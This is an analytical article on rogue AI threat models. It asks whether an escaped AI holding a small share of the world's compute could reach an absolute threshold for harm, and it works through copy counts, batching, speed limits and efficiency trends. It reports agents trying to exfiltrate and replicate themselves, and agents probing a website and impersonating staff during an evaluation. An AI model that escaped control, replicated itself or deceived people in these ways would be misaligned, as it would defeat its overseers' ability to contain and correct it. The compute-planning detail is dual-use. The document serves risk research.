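# Absolute capability thresholds versus relative compute shares in rogue AI scenarios

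## A small share of compute and the amount of work needed for harm

A rogue AI is an AI system that runs and pursues goals outside the control of its developer and any authorised operator. How much harm it could do depends partly on its hardware. Large companies hold most of the specialised chips that AI models run on, and a system that escaped its developer would presumably get hold of only a few. Many people find this reassuring because the rogue AI's opponents could run far more copies of any model it could run. Others answer that some harms require only a certain amount of work, however much compute the opponents have, and that the hardware needed for that work shrinks as models become more efficient.

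### Chips, copies and speed

*Compute* means the computing hardware available to an actor, and the calculations it can do in a given time. Analysts usually measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would match the hardware's performance. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the world's stock was above 15 million in January 2026 and needed more than 10 gigawatts of power. One per cent of that, a share often used in discussions of rogue AI, is about 150,000 H100-equivalents and 100 megawatts. For comparison, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, estimates that the AI company xAI had a cluster of about 200,000 H100s at the end of 2024. A rogue AI with 1% would be a large industrial operation, and a realistic share might be far smaller.

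*Inference* is running a trained model. The model reads and writes text in *tokens*, each roughly a short word or part of a word. A *copy* is one running instance that works on its own task, and many copies can share one set of chips. *Serial speed* is the number of tokens one copy produces per second.

The number of copies and their speed are separate quantities that draw on the same hardware. According to vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used program for running models, cost efficiency determines how many agents fit in a fixed hardware budget, and latency determines how quickly each agent works. Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 is a million copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. Fifty million copies at human speed would think through as much text in a day, but they could not finish a long chain of steps, each dependent on the last, any sooner than one person could.

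Converting a count of running AI copies into an amount of finished work takes further assumptions. In October 2025, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI's token output was equivalent to 7 million human-equivalent workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covered only tasks that models of the time could already do. In November 2026, a test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee.

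### Rogue AI and defenders

Some writers define a rogue AI more narrowly. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, another author's variation on the AI 2027 scenario, reserves the term for systems that replicate themselves without human oversight. The broader definition also includes a system that stays on one stolen cluster. Replication is still one of the abilities researchers watch most closely. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines it as a system's ability to independently create and maintain copies of itself. The paper divides this ability into adaptation and exfiltration (getting the model's weights, or trained parameters, out of the developer's systems).

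How close real systems are to causing such harm keeps changing. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that loss of control would require several abilities working together over long periods, and that this was beyond the systems of the day. However, its chart of replication skills showed results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which were already old by then. In May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) noted that frontier agents had already attempted to exfiltrate and replicate themselves in controlled evaluations.

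*Defenders* are the people, institutions and AI systems under their control that work to prevent or limit the harm. Most of the world's chips are used for other work, so a comparison of 1% against 99% is misleading because it counts everyone other than the rogue AI as a defender. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, likely users of the rest include smaller developers, people running open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), and non-language systems such as recommenders. Someone could in principle reassign the chips that run a video recommender to the search for a rogue AI, but those chips don't contribute to defense until that happens.

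### The scarcity argument and the reply

According to the scarcity argument, a rogue AI could run only a few copies of itself. A capable model takes many chips to run, and a rogue AI would have few because it would have to steal them, rent them or hide on them. Its opponents would run many copies of models at least as good, and those copies would find its weak points, close off its routes and eventually shut it down.

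The argument that a rogue AI would be limited by its small share of compute contains two claims. The first is that the AI may be unable to run, or only barely able to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* leans toward this claim, cautioning that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and substantially more hardware. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, disagrees, arguing that frontier models are small enough relative to existing clusters that a catastrophically dangerous one could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster. The second claim is that the rogue AI would be outnumbered even if it ran perfectly well. A hidden cluster doesn't rebut this claim, so one could accept everything in *The Closing Window* and still expect the rogue AI to lose.

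More efficient inference can enable a rogue AI to cause harm even if its share of the world's compute stays the same, provided the harm takes a fixed amount of work. Suppose the world's AI chips can run 100,000 copies of a capable model, and a rogue AI controls 1% of the chips. It runs 1,000 copies and faces 99,000. If inference then comes to need a tenth as much compute for everyone, the rogue AI runs 10,000 copies and faces 990,000. It is still outnumbered 99 to 1, so if the harm depends on the ratio, nothing has changed. But if the harm takes 5,000 copies working for a month, whatever anyone else is doing, the rogue AI has gone from having a fifth of the copies it needs to having twice as many as it needs, on the same chips.

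A tenfold drop is plausible, since Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. It is unclear, though, how much of that decline would carry over to a rogue AI's own chips. The copy counts are illustrative, and the real numbers are likely to be larger. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, to estimate how many agents the chips of 2025 to 2027 could support. Epoch AI summarises the estimate as 33 to 171 million agents at once for frontier models, and up to billions for efficient open models. One per cent of the frontier range is 330,000 to 1.7 million copies.

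The reply works only for harms with an *absolute threshold*: an amount of work, a number of copies or a speed that suffices however much the defenders have. The older literature on AI risk contains an extreme case. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes the classic position as holding that one rogue superintelligence is enough to end the game, which puts the threshold at a single copy, provided the copy is clever enough. (Even there, the author expects the superintelligence to win by first finding a way to expand its power base.)

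A *relative threshold* is the minimum ratio of the rogue AI's resources to the defenders' needed for the harm to occur. A closely related measure sets the danger line as a share of the total. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the research group EleutherAI, models the AI labour that goes into building new AI and marks the situation as high-risk once uncooperative systems supply more than 10% of it. EleutherAI admits that 10% is somewhat arbitrary. Making all AI labour ten times cheaper would not change the uncooperative systems' share.

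### Three meanings of a fixed slice

"A rogue AI with 1% of compute" can mean at least three things, and people often switch between them when arguing. The rogue AI may hold a fixed set of chips, such as a cluster it has taken over and cannot enlarge. It may hold a fixed share of a growing stock of chips, which would require it to spread into new data centres as fast as companies build them. Or it may have a fixed budget, such as stolen money or a steady income, and buy as much hardware as it can with that.

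These come apart quickly because the world's stock of chips is growing so fast. Total computing capacity has risen about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, as Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found. For the price of hardware there is Dean's forecast, in which the total cost of owning one H100-equivalent falls from $25,000 in 2025 to $15,000 in 2027. Take a rogue AI that starts in January 2026 with 150,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the stock. At Dean's 2025 cost this is a budget of $3.75 billion, which again shows how generous the 1% assumption is. If both trends hold for two years, the three cases end up here:

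| What stays fixed | H100-equivalents after two years | Share of world stock after two years |
|---|---|---|
| The chips | 150,000 | 0.09% |
| The share | 1.6 million | 1% |
| The budget | 250,000 | 0.15% |

Dean expected the stock to grow more slowly, by a factor of 2.25 a year, which would leave the fixed set of chips with a 0.2% share instead of 0.09%. The order of the three cases stays the same.

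The gap between the first two rows is probably wider when measured in copies. Newer chips are especially good at running agents, and the world's capacity for that kind of inference grew 4.6-fold in one year while its raw 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. A rogue AI stuck on old chips gets none of these hardware gains and benefits only from better software and better models.

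The claim that a rogue AI with 1% of compute still faces the other 99% after inference gets cheaper holds over time only if its share stays fixed. With a fixed number of chips or a fixed budget, it can run more copies each year and still fall further behind. Falling behind hurts its chances only if the threshold for harm is relative rather than absolute.

### Where the counting of copies comes from

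The habit of measuring AI danger by the number of copies comes largely from *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay by GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky on the blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky argued that AI with only human-level ability would be dangerous enough, because there could be so many copies of it. Earlier writers had mostly imagined a single system vastly more intelligent than any human.

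Training a model takes far more computation than running it, and Karnofsky used this gap to estimate how many copies of a human-level system could run at once. He assumed that such a system would arrive around 2036, take about 10^30 calculations to train, and need about 10^14 calculations a second to run. The training computation would then be enough for 10^16 seconds of running time, or roughly 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year each, which Karnofsky put at 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and research how to run AI more efficiently, which might raise the number of copies into the billions.

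Karnofsky rested the danger on a ratio: "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." This is a relative measure, but it compares AIs with people, and cheaper inference doesn't produce more people, so every efficiency gain moves the ratio towards the AIs. Efficiency gains multiply both sides only once the defenders have AIs of their own that they can trust. Karnofsky considered the objection that a "balance of power" among many companies and governments would provide such a defence, and thought it would fail if AIs everywhere were willing to coordinate against humans. His main calculation doesn't cover a lone rogue AI facing AIs that stay loyal, since it assumes the hostile side has all the compute of a leading developer.

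He did discuss a small share of compute in an appendix, for a world where humans have chosen to run very few human-level AIs. A single system could break into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruit human allies, make money and buy more server space until it was running a great many copies. In this scenario, the initial share has to be big enough for the system to start growing, and the harm comes later, from the larger number of copies.

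Later writers also estimated how many instances of a model could run, and they considered how fast each would work. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects that the resources used to train a model will be enough to run millions of instances of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

A recent forum post considered very small models. Its author granted that a single model with little compute probably can't do much against hardened infrastructure, but doubted that anyone could stop a model of 7 to 70 billion parameters, specially tuned for the purpose, from spreading across the internet like the ILOVEYOU worm of 2000. The post relied mostly on biological analogies, such as bacteria that acquire resistance to antibiotics, and included no measurements. Someone replied that, at best, the abilities needed for rogue replication come only with much larger models,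 which use far more compute per token. The reply also cited research implying that attackers gain no significant advantage over defenders as AI improves. The post and this research could both be right, because a small model might become capable enough to spread even if AI gives attackers no significant advantage overall.

### A scale between the two kinds of threshold

Few real harms will fall at either extreme. A burglar whose tools improve every year will eventually open a lock that never changes, but he will get no closer if the owner replaces the lock each year and the new locks improve as fast as the tools. Most owners are somewhere in between, because they upgrade only occasionally or fit a better front door and forget the window.

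The threshold elasticity, ε, measures how much the work needed for a harm rises when defenders do more. The term isn't established in the literature. At ε = 0, the work needed stays the same whatever defenders do, and the threshold is purely absolute. At ε = 1, the work needed rises in proportion to what defenders do, and the threshold is purely relative. Suppose inference becomes ten times cheaper and both the rogue AI and the defenders do ten times as much. At ε = 0, the rogue AI can do ten times as large a fraction of the work needed as before. At ε = 1, that fraction is unchanged. At ε = 0.5, the work needed rises by a factor of about three, so the fraction the rogue AI can do also rises by a factor of about three.

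## How a given set of chips turns into copies and speed

The same 1,000 chips might run no copies of a model, a few thousand, or tens of thousands. The number depends on how large the model is, how much memory the chips have and how fast each copy has to work.

### The memory floor

A chip can run a model at a useful speed only if the model's parameters fit in its fast memory, or in the combined memory of a group of closely connected chips. An H100 has 80 GB, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, so a model that takes up 500 GB needs at least seven of them. A rogue AI of that size with only six could not run even one copy at a useful speed, however fast the chips were. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how quickly and cheaply chips can serve language models, which gives an infinite wait per token for any group of chips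 too small to hold the parameters. Hobbyists run large models from a computer's ordinary memory, but at about ten tokens a second or fewer.

This floor depends on the number of parameters and the number of bits used to store each one. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2,000 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 500 GB at 4 bits. Using fewer bits can matter more to someone with a handful of chips than to someone with a million, because it can determine whether the model runs at all.

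Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, one of the largest open-weight models of 2026, gives an idea of the minimum hardware now needed to run one copy of such a model. It is listed as having 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 104 billion for any one token. AMD (2026) puts the parameter file at about 1.56 terabytes and confirms that the model runs on a single server with eight of AMD's MI355X chips. Spheron (2026), a company that rents out chips, calculates that eight of Nvidia's B200 chips can't load the model because they fall about 25 GB short, less than 2% of the memory it needs, while eight of the newer B300s have 743 GB to spare. On H100s, the model needs four servers of eight chips each.

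In November 2026 Spheron charged $53.92 an hour for the eight B300s and $70.40 for the 32 H100s. At those prices, running a single copy of Kimi K3 for a year would cost at least about $470,000 on the B300s or $620,000 on the H100s. A rogue AI would need roughly the income of a small business to pay for that. In *AgentX*, a set of speed tests for AI chips, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) use Kimi K3 as a stand-in for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5, which they believe are about the same size.

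Every copy also needs its own memory for the KV cache, a processed record of the text it has read and written so far. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, Erdil puts the cache at about 360 kilobytes per token, so a copy with 100,000 tokens in its context needs 36 GB. DeepSeek-V3 stores the record more compactly, at about 60 kilobytes per token, and needs 6 GB for the same number of tokens.

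Memory above the floor is therefore worth more than memory below it. Quilici and colleagues replayed recorded sessions of AI coding agents on two servers, each running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with about 1.6 trillion parameters. The B300 server had 50% more memory than the B200 server but about twice as much room for working memory (43 million tokens versus 22 million), because the model takes up the same space on both and all of the extra memory goes to the copies. The B300 server handled 384 sessions at once, and the B200 server handled 196.

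### Batching

Once the model fits, the number of copies follows from a simple division:

copies = total tokens per second ÷ tokens per second per copy

The chips' total output depends partly on how many copies each chip serves at once. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and do about two calculations with each of them. Reading is slow compared with calculating, so if the chip serves only one copy, its calculating units are idle nearly all the time. Operators therefore use *batching*, which means serving many copies in one pass so that the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them.

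In Erdil's simplest case, with the whole model on one chip, the time per token is whichever of these is longer:

- time to read the parameters = pN / B
- time to calculate = 2Nb / C

In each pass, a chip reads the model's parameters from memory once and calculates one token for every copy in the batch. The reading time depends on the model's size in bytes and how fast the chip reads memory. The calculating time depends on the number of parameters and the chip's calculations per second, and only it grows with the number of copies. For example, a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 16 GB. An H100 reads 3.3 terabytes a second, so one pass takes about 5 milliseconds and a single copy produces about 200 tokens a second. The calculating time equals the reading time at a batch of about 300 copies. Up to that point, adding copies doesn't slow the others, and the chip's total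 output rises from 200 tokens a second to about 60,000. Beyond it, each added copy slows all the others.

Real systems do less well. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment on Nvidia's A800 chips in which the cost per token fell 2.6-fold as the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48. The same hardware was therefore producing 2.6 times as much output for six times as many requests, so each request ran at a bit under half its former speed.

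Part of the reason is that copies share the parameters, but each has its own working memory, called the KV cache. A chip must read each copy's cache separately for every token, so batching doesn't reduce those reads. This matters more for agents than for chatbots, because agents accumulate long histories of instructions, files and results. In the DeepSeek tests by Quilici and colleagues, half the requests had more than 88,000 tokens of input, and one in ten had more than 272,000.

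### A worked example with 1,000 chips

Suppose a rogue AI has 1,000 chips with 80 GB of memory each, in 125 servers of eight. Its model has a trillion parameters at 4 bits each, so it takes up 500 GB and fits on one server, which has 640 GB. If each server produces 2,000 tokens a second and each copy works at 50 tokens a second, a server can run 40 copies, and all 125 servers can run 5,000.

Both speeds in this example are assumptions, but Erdil's calculated figures can replace them. He worked out efficient ways to serve several well-known models on H100s, at roughly the balance of speed and price that commercial providers choose. His figures come from his mathematical model and assume short texts. For GPT-4, he had to rely on an outside report of its design.

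| Model | Chips per group | Copies per group | Tokens per second per copy | Copies on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed example | 8 | 40 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8 | 58 | 61 | 7,250 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54 | 247 | 116 | about 4,400 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 213 | 61 | 2,130 |

Eight chips produce a total of about 1,000 tokens a second with GPT-4, 3,500 with Llama and 4,200 with DeepSeek-V3, so the assumed 2,000 is reasonable.

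Working memory is a bigger worry. After loading the model, each server in the example has 140 GB left, or 3.5 GB for each of its 40 copies. DeepSeek-V3 uses 60 kilobytes per token, so each copy could hold about 58,000 tokens. With Mistral Large 2, which uses 360 kilobytes per token, each copy could hold fewer than 10,000, which is very little for an agent in the middle of a long task. If every copy needed the 88,000 tokens of a typical agent request, even DeepSeek-V3 would fit only 26 copies per server, or 3,250 in all.

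Newer chips can run many more copies. At 384 sessions per server, 125 servers of B300s (1,000 chips) would handle 48,000 sessions of a model larger than the one in the example. That count may overstate how many copies could work continuously, because the replays keep the original timing of requests, and a session does nothing while it waits for a tool or a person. A B300 also has 3.6 times the memory of an H100. Still, the number of copies that 1,000 chips can run can differ about tenfold depending on the type of chip.

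A commercial provider's figures may also understate how many copies a patient operator could run. Customers pay a lot for quick answers, and Erdil found that providers' choices made sense if a token's value rose with roughly the cube of its speed. A rogue AI whose work could wait would have less reason to sacrifice total output for speed. It could use the slow, high-output settings that Quilici and colleagues consider practical for very long-running agents, and run more copies on the same hardware, as long as their working memory fits.

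### Copies, speed or longer reasoning

Suppose that the 1,000 chips become ten times as productive, so that total output rises from 250,000 tokens a second to 2.5 million. The rogue AI can use the gain to run more copies, to run the same copies faster, or to let each copy reason for longer about each task. If a task takes a million tokens to begin with (another assumption), the choices look like this:

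| Use of the gain | Copies | Tokens per second per copy | Tokens per task | Time per task | Tasks per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gain yet | 5,000 | 50 | 1 million | 5.6 hours | 21,600 |
| More copies | 50,000 | 50 | 1 million | 5.6 hours | 216,000 |
| More speed | 5,000 | 500 | 1 million | 33 minutes | 216,000 |
| Longer reasoning | 50,000 | 50 | 10 million | 56 hours | 21,600 |

Running ten times as many copies, or running each copy ten times as fast, finishes ten times as many tasks in a day. Many slow copies can search thousands of independent targets just as well as fewer fast ones, but a plan of 50 dependent steps takes almost 12 days at 5.6 hours a step and a little over one day at 33 minutes a step. If defenders would notice within a week, only the faster copies would finish the plan in time.

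Longer reasoning may let a copy succeed at tasks it used to fail, though it doesn't increase the number of finished tasks. For a harm that depends on one very difficult step, this could matter more than any number of extra copies, which may bring diminishing returns anyway.

The rogue AI often can't convert the gain freely into any of these, although the table assumes it can. Fifty thousand copies on 125 servers is 400 per server. If each server had 140 GB of spare memory, each copy would get 0.35 GB, enough for about 6,000 tokens of text in a compact design. If the tenfold gain came only from reducing the amount of calculation, most of those copies wouldn't fit unless the model or the record each copy keeps also shrank.

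### Why speed is harder to raise than numbers

There are stricter limits on converting the gain into speed. A copy normally produces its tokens one after another, because each depends on those before it. An operator can speed up a single copy by spreading the model over more chips, so that each chip reads fewer parameters. But the chips must then combine their partial results several times in every layer, and no chip can continue until the exchange is complete.

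Erdil expresses this in a simple formula for a model spread over n chips:

time per token = 4L × 2 µs × (√n − 1) + M / (nB)

L is the number of layers, M the memory the parameters take up, and B the reading speed of one chip. The left-hand term is communication time, at about one microsecond per hop between chips, and it grows with n. The right-hand term is reading time, which shrinks as n grows. A copy therefore runs fastest at a certain number of chips, and adding more slows it down regardless of budget.

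Llama 3 70B at 16 bits runs fastest on about 26 chips. Reading then takes 1.6 milliseconds per token and communication takes 2.6, for a speed of 234 tokens a second. With ten times as many chips, reading would fall to 0.16 milliseconds, but communication would rise to almost 10, cutting the speed to about 100 tokens a second. Engineers would connect that many chips in a better pattern, so the real slowdown would be smaller. Erdil's fuller model, which accounts for this and for limits on how much data the links can carry, still gives top speeds of only 106 to 215 tokens a second for five large models on H100s. Those speeds include the gain from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass.

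The last gains in speed also greatly reduce the number of copies a set of chips can run. Erdil's maximum for DeepSeek-V3 is 215 tokens a second, with 14 chips serving a single copy, so 1,000 chips would run 71 copies. At the efficient setting of 116 tokens a second, they would run about 4,400. Hardly any operator would choose the maximum speed, since slightly larger batches would recover much of the lost output.

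Better hardware and smaller models raise speed less than proportionally. According to Erdil, doubling a chip's memory bandwidth cuts the time per token by about 20% at most when texts are short. Groq's chips, which are designed for fast inference, had 24 times the bandwidth of an H100 but served models only two to three times as fast as the quickest provider on Nvidia hardware. Erdil calculates that the top speed for Llama 3 70B rose from 105 tokens a second on Nvidia's V100 to 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100. Top speed also rises roughly with the square root of the reduction in parameters. A model with a tenth as many parameters runs about three times as fast, so a tenfold rise in speed would take a model a hundred times smaller.

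Speeds in 2026 are consistent with this. In August, Quilici and colleagues compared Nvidia and AMD chips serving GLM 5.3, whose predecessor has 744 billion parameters, at 150 tokens a second per user. That is three times the speed assumed in the 1,000-chip example, but the "more speed" row of the table needs ten times the assumed speed. Their tests didn't include hardware like Groq's, so 150 isn't the year's record. But a rogue AI on ordinary data-centre chips would probably have to use most of a tenfold gain for extra copies or longer reasoning.

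A given number of chips may run fewer copies, or run them more slowly, if the chips are scattered. Chips inside one H100 server can send each other data at 450 GB a second, compared with 50 GB a second between chips in different servers of the same cluster. Links between distant sites are generally much slower. Little is lost if every site has a full server that can hold the model, because copies on different servers don't need to exchange partial results. But 1,000 single chips in 1,000 places couldn't run the 500 GB model at any useful speed, even though together they have 160 times the memory it requires. The memory floor applies to each closely connected group of chips, so a large total of stolen or rented chips may include few that can run the model.

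### How small 1,000 chips is

In January 2026, the world had at least 15 million H100-equivalents, so 1,000 H100s were less than 0.007% of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.7 million at the end of 2025, 1,700 times as many as the rogue AI in the example.

The stock has grown a lot since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, or an average of 1,000 in a little over an hour. If the stock grew by a factor of 2.25 to 3.3 during 2026, it would reach 34 to 50 million H100-equivalents by January 2027. The rogue AI's share would fall to 0.002–0.003%, but it would still have 5,000 copies.

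These shares are rough. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its estimates have a 90% interval that spans about a factor of two, and they count chips delivered, some of which may not be running yet. H100-equivalents also measure only theoretical 8-bit calculations per second and leave out memory, which often determines how many copies a chip can run. An actor with 1% of the world's H100-equivalents could therefore have noticeably more or less than 1% of the copies.

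Five copies per chip gives a sensible answer at larger scale. A 1% share, or 150,000 H100-equivalents, would run 750,000 copies. That is within the range of 330,000 to 1.7 million implied by Li and Bye's estimate from memory shipments, though their estimate covers a somewhat different stock of chips.

### The Rogue Replication Timeline

The best-known numerical estimates of a rogue AI population come from a fictional scenario, Alvin Ånestrand's May 2025 variation on *AI 2027*. In it, rogue AIs start to spread in mid-2026, after a developer openly releases a sufficiently capable model. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others deliberately release copies with cryptocurrency to get started. By November 2026 there are about 100,000 instances, of which 70% try to earn money, 20% engage in cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% are destructive. The population reaches about 1 million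 in early 2027, after a much stronger model leaks, and 1.7 million by mid-2027. The scenario comes with supporting forecasts, but its figures are one author's guesses and shouldn't count as evidence that such growth is likely.

When a commenter on the *AI 2027* variation expected larger effects, someone replied that the leaked model, which is roughly human-level at many tasks, is too large for the rogue population ever to exceed "a few million instances at most". That limit depends on both the model's size and the number of chips the rogue AIs can get. Dean expected the world to have 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Even at one copy per H100-equivalent, 1.7 million copies would need less than 2% of them. A ceiling of a few million therefore mostly assumes that the rogue AIs have limited access to chips, whether through money, theft or careless cloud providers.

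The number of instances is also a poor guide to the hardware involved. If 100,000 rogue instances each had their own B300 server, they would need 800,000 chips and, at Spheron's price, about $5.4 million an hour. If they ran 384 to a server, they would need 261 servers and about $14,000 an hour. Instances on separate servers are harder to shut down all at once, but they give up nearly all the benefit of batching. A rogue population would have to trade resilience against batching, and its size would depend heavily on that choice.

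By December 2026, Ånestrand's date for the first 100,000 self-replicating systems had passed. Moonshot AI had published the parameters of Kimi K3, which met part of the scenario's starting condition, but that doesn't mean Kimi K3 can replicate without help. In November, Epoch AI reported three October events in which AI agents probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, without gaining access to private data. The agents were taking part in another organisation's alignment evaluation. Their behaviour resembles some of what Ånestrand imagined, but it doesn't show how many self-replicating systems exist, so it neither supports nor refutes his figure.

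## Which efficiency gains reach chips a rogue AI already holds

The *efficiency factor*, f, is the factor by which useful work per unit of compute grows in a year. If a rogue AI keeps the same chips for two years, it can do nine times as much work by the end at f = 3, but only about a fifth more at f = 1.1. Published estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, mostly because they include different sources of savings, some of which do not increase the work a rogue AI can do on chips it already has.

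### Five sources of cheaper inference

Inference gets cheaper when chips improve, when the software that runs models improves, when smaller models match larger ones, when models finish a task in fewer tokens, and when sellers accept lower profits. Who benefits depends on what kind of slice the rogue AI holds:

| Source of the gain | Fixed chips | Fixed share of the world's stock | Fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
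| Better chips | No | Yes, if it keeps obtaining new ones | Yes |
| Better serving software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller models of equal ability | Only with the new parameters | Only with the new parameters | Yes |
| Fewer tokens per task | Mostly with new parameters | Mostly with new parameters | Yes |
| Lower profit margins | No | No | Yes |

Newer chips help a rogue AI only if it gets hold of them. Epoch AI's growth rates for agent capacity and 8-bit computing capacity imply that the average unit of compute became about 1.8 times as productive at running agents in one year. Buyers also gain from falling hardware prices, by a factor of about 1.3 a year in Dean's forecast.

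Serving software loads the model, groups requests into batches and manages memory. At every step, an agent sends the model nearly the same long text, with a little added at the end. If the software keeps the processed record of that text, the chips don't have to process it again. SemiAnalysis describes programs that route each conversation to the chips that already hold its record, and programs that move records from the chips' fast memory to ordinary memory or disks. Moving records out would leave room for more copies of the AI. Much of this software is free to download, so a rogue AI could install it on the chips it already has.

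Software gains alone may be small, though. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and found that the price of any given model fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. If serving software had doubled the output of each chip and competition had made providers pass on the savings, those prices would have halved. This is weak evidence that a rogue AI that never changes its model might have an f not far above 1, because providers may have kept the savings or spent them on faster answers.

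Smaller models can bring far larger gains. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it scored 67% on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks. In July 2024 a Llama model with 8 billion parameters got the same score, according to Epoch AI's price data. On Erdil's figures, 1,000 H100s running GPT-4 produce about 130,000 tokens a second. Running an 8-billion-parameter model, the same chips could ideally produce 60 million, several hundred times as many. But the smaller model did worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scoring 71% to GPT-4's 86%. A rogue AI could therefore rely less on such a replacement for harms that require more varied work.

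It would also need the new parameters, which create a problem that an ordinary company doesn't have. A model's goals, so far as it has any, are in its parameters, so a rogue AI that handed its work to a downloaded model would be relying on a system that might not share its goals. It could use the new model as a tool for narrow jobs or train a smaller imitation of itself, but training takes compute and the imitation might turn out differently.

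Using fewer tokens per task can save time as well as compute. Epoch AI compared two runs with the same score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The April 2025 run took about 43 million output tokens, and the December run took about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold, so each token in the later run cost nearly three times as much. A fixed set of chips would do about three times as much work if the higher price reflected a larger model, and more than eight times as much if it was mostly profit.

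A copy that needs fewer tokens also finishes sooner if it generates them at the same speed. In the 1,000-chip example, the FrontierMath reduction would cut the plan of 50 dependent steps from almost 12 days to about 32 hours. Most such reductions come from new training, so a rogue AI would again usually need new parameters, though it might achieve part of the reduction by giving its existing model better instructions and tools.

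Lower profit margins make tokens cheaper for customers, but they don't help a rogue AI running on chips it already holds. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of margins by comparing prices for closed models with prices for open-weight models, which face more competition and so carry little markup. Its figures for all models and for open-weight models alone imply that falling margins cut prices by an extra factor of about 1.2 a year on science questions and 2.5 on competition mathematics. A rogue AI that bought tokens from a commercial provider would benefit, but the provider could inspect its work and cut it off.

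### Why the price estimates disagree

Most estimates fix a score on a test and track the least money needed to reach it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, calls this *expenditure at fixed score* and points out that it is finite only if the model can reach the score. A high f therefore doesn't help a rogue AI whose model can't do the task at any price.

The largest figures come from a 2025 study in which Epoch AI tracked the price per token of matching older models' scores on six benchmarks. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and answered 33% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, answered 53% correctly at $0.12 per million tokens. On the study's fitted trend, the price of matching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores, the annual decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, with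 a median of 50-fold, or 200-fold when only data since January 2024 is counted. Epoch AI warned that the fastest drops were also the most recent and might not persist.

Price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a task takes, and newer reasoning models generate far more of them. Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest available price. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on a mock mathematics competition. They estimated a 4.7-fold annual drop on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, but had so few models that the data were also compatible with no progress. They attribute the difference from Epoch AI's figures to counting tokens, starting at a later date, and having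 almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

Their method also comes closest to measuring f for fixed chips, because it can exclude gains that those chips don't get. Using only open-weight models removes most of the change in margins and gives an annual factor of 4.6 on the science questions and 4.7 on the mathematics. Dividing by the fall in hardware prices reduces these factors to 3.2 and 3.3. The 90% interval for the science figure runs from 1.5 to 6.8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which pools four estimates of efficiency progress, calls inference efficiency the ideal measure and gives this estimate half the total weight.

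The hardware correction could be too small. Gundlach and colleagues divide by about 1.43 to account for the general fall in the price of computing. If inference hardware improved faster, less of the gain came from software and models. Suppose that each year a dollar bought 1.3 times as much compute and each unit of compute became 1.8 times as good at inference. Hardware would then account for a factor of 2.3, leaving a factor of about 2 for fixed chips. The 1.8 figure comes from later agent workloads, so it may not apply to short test questions in 2024 and 2025.

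Saad-Falcon and colleagues, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, also found a lower figure in an experiment that held hardware constant. Energy efficiency rose 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2025, or about 1.8-fold a year.

The rate depends heavily on how demanding the task is. On the science questions, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The cost of new abilities seems to fall quickly, perhaps because developers haven't yet had time to make them efficient. If a harm required an ability that current models can barely manage, the number of copies a slice could run for it might at first grow much faster than it would at an average f.

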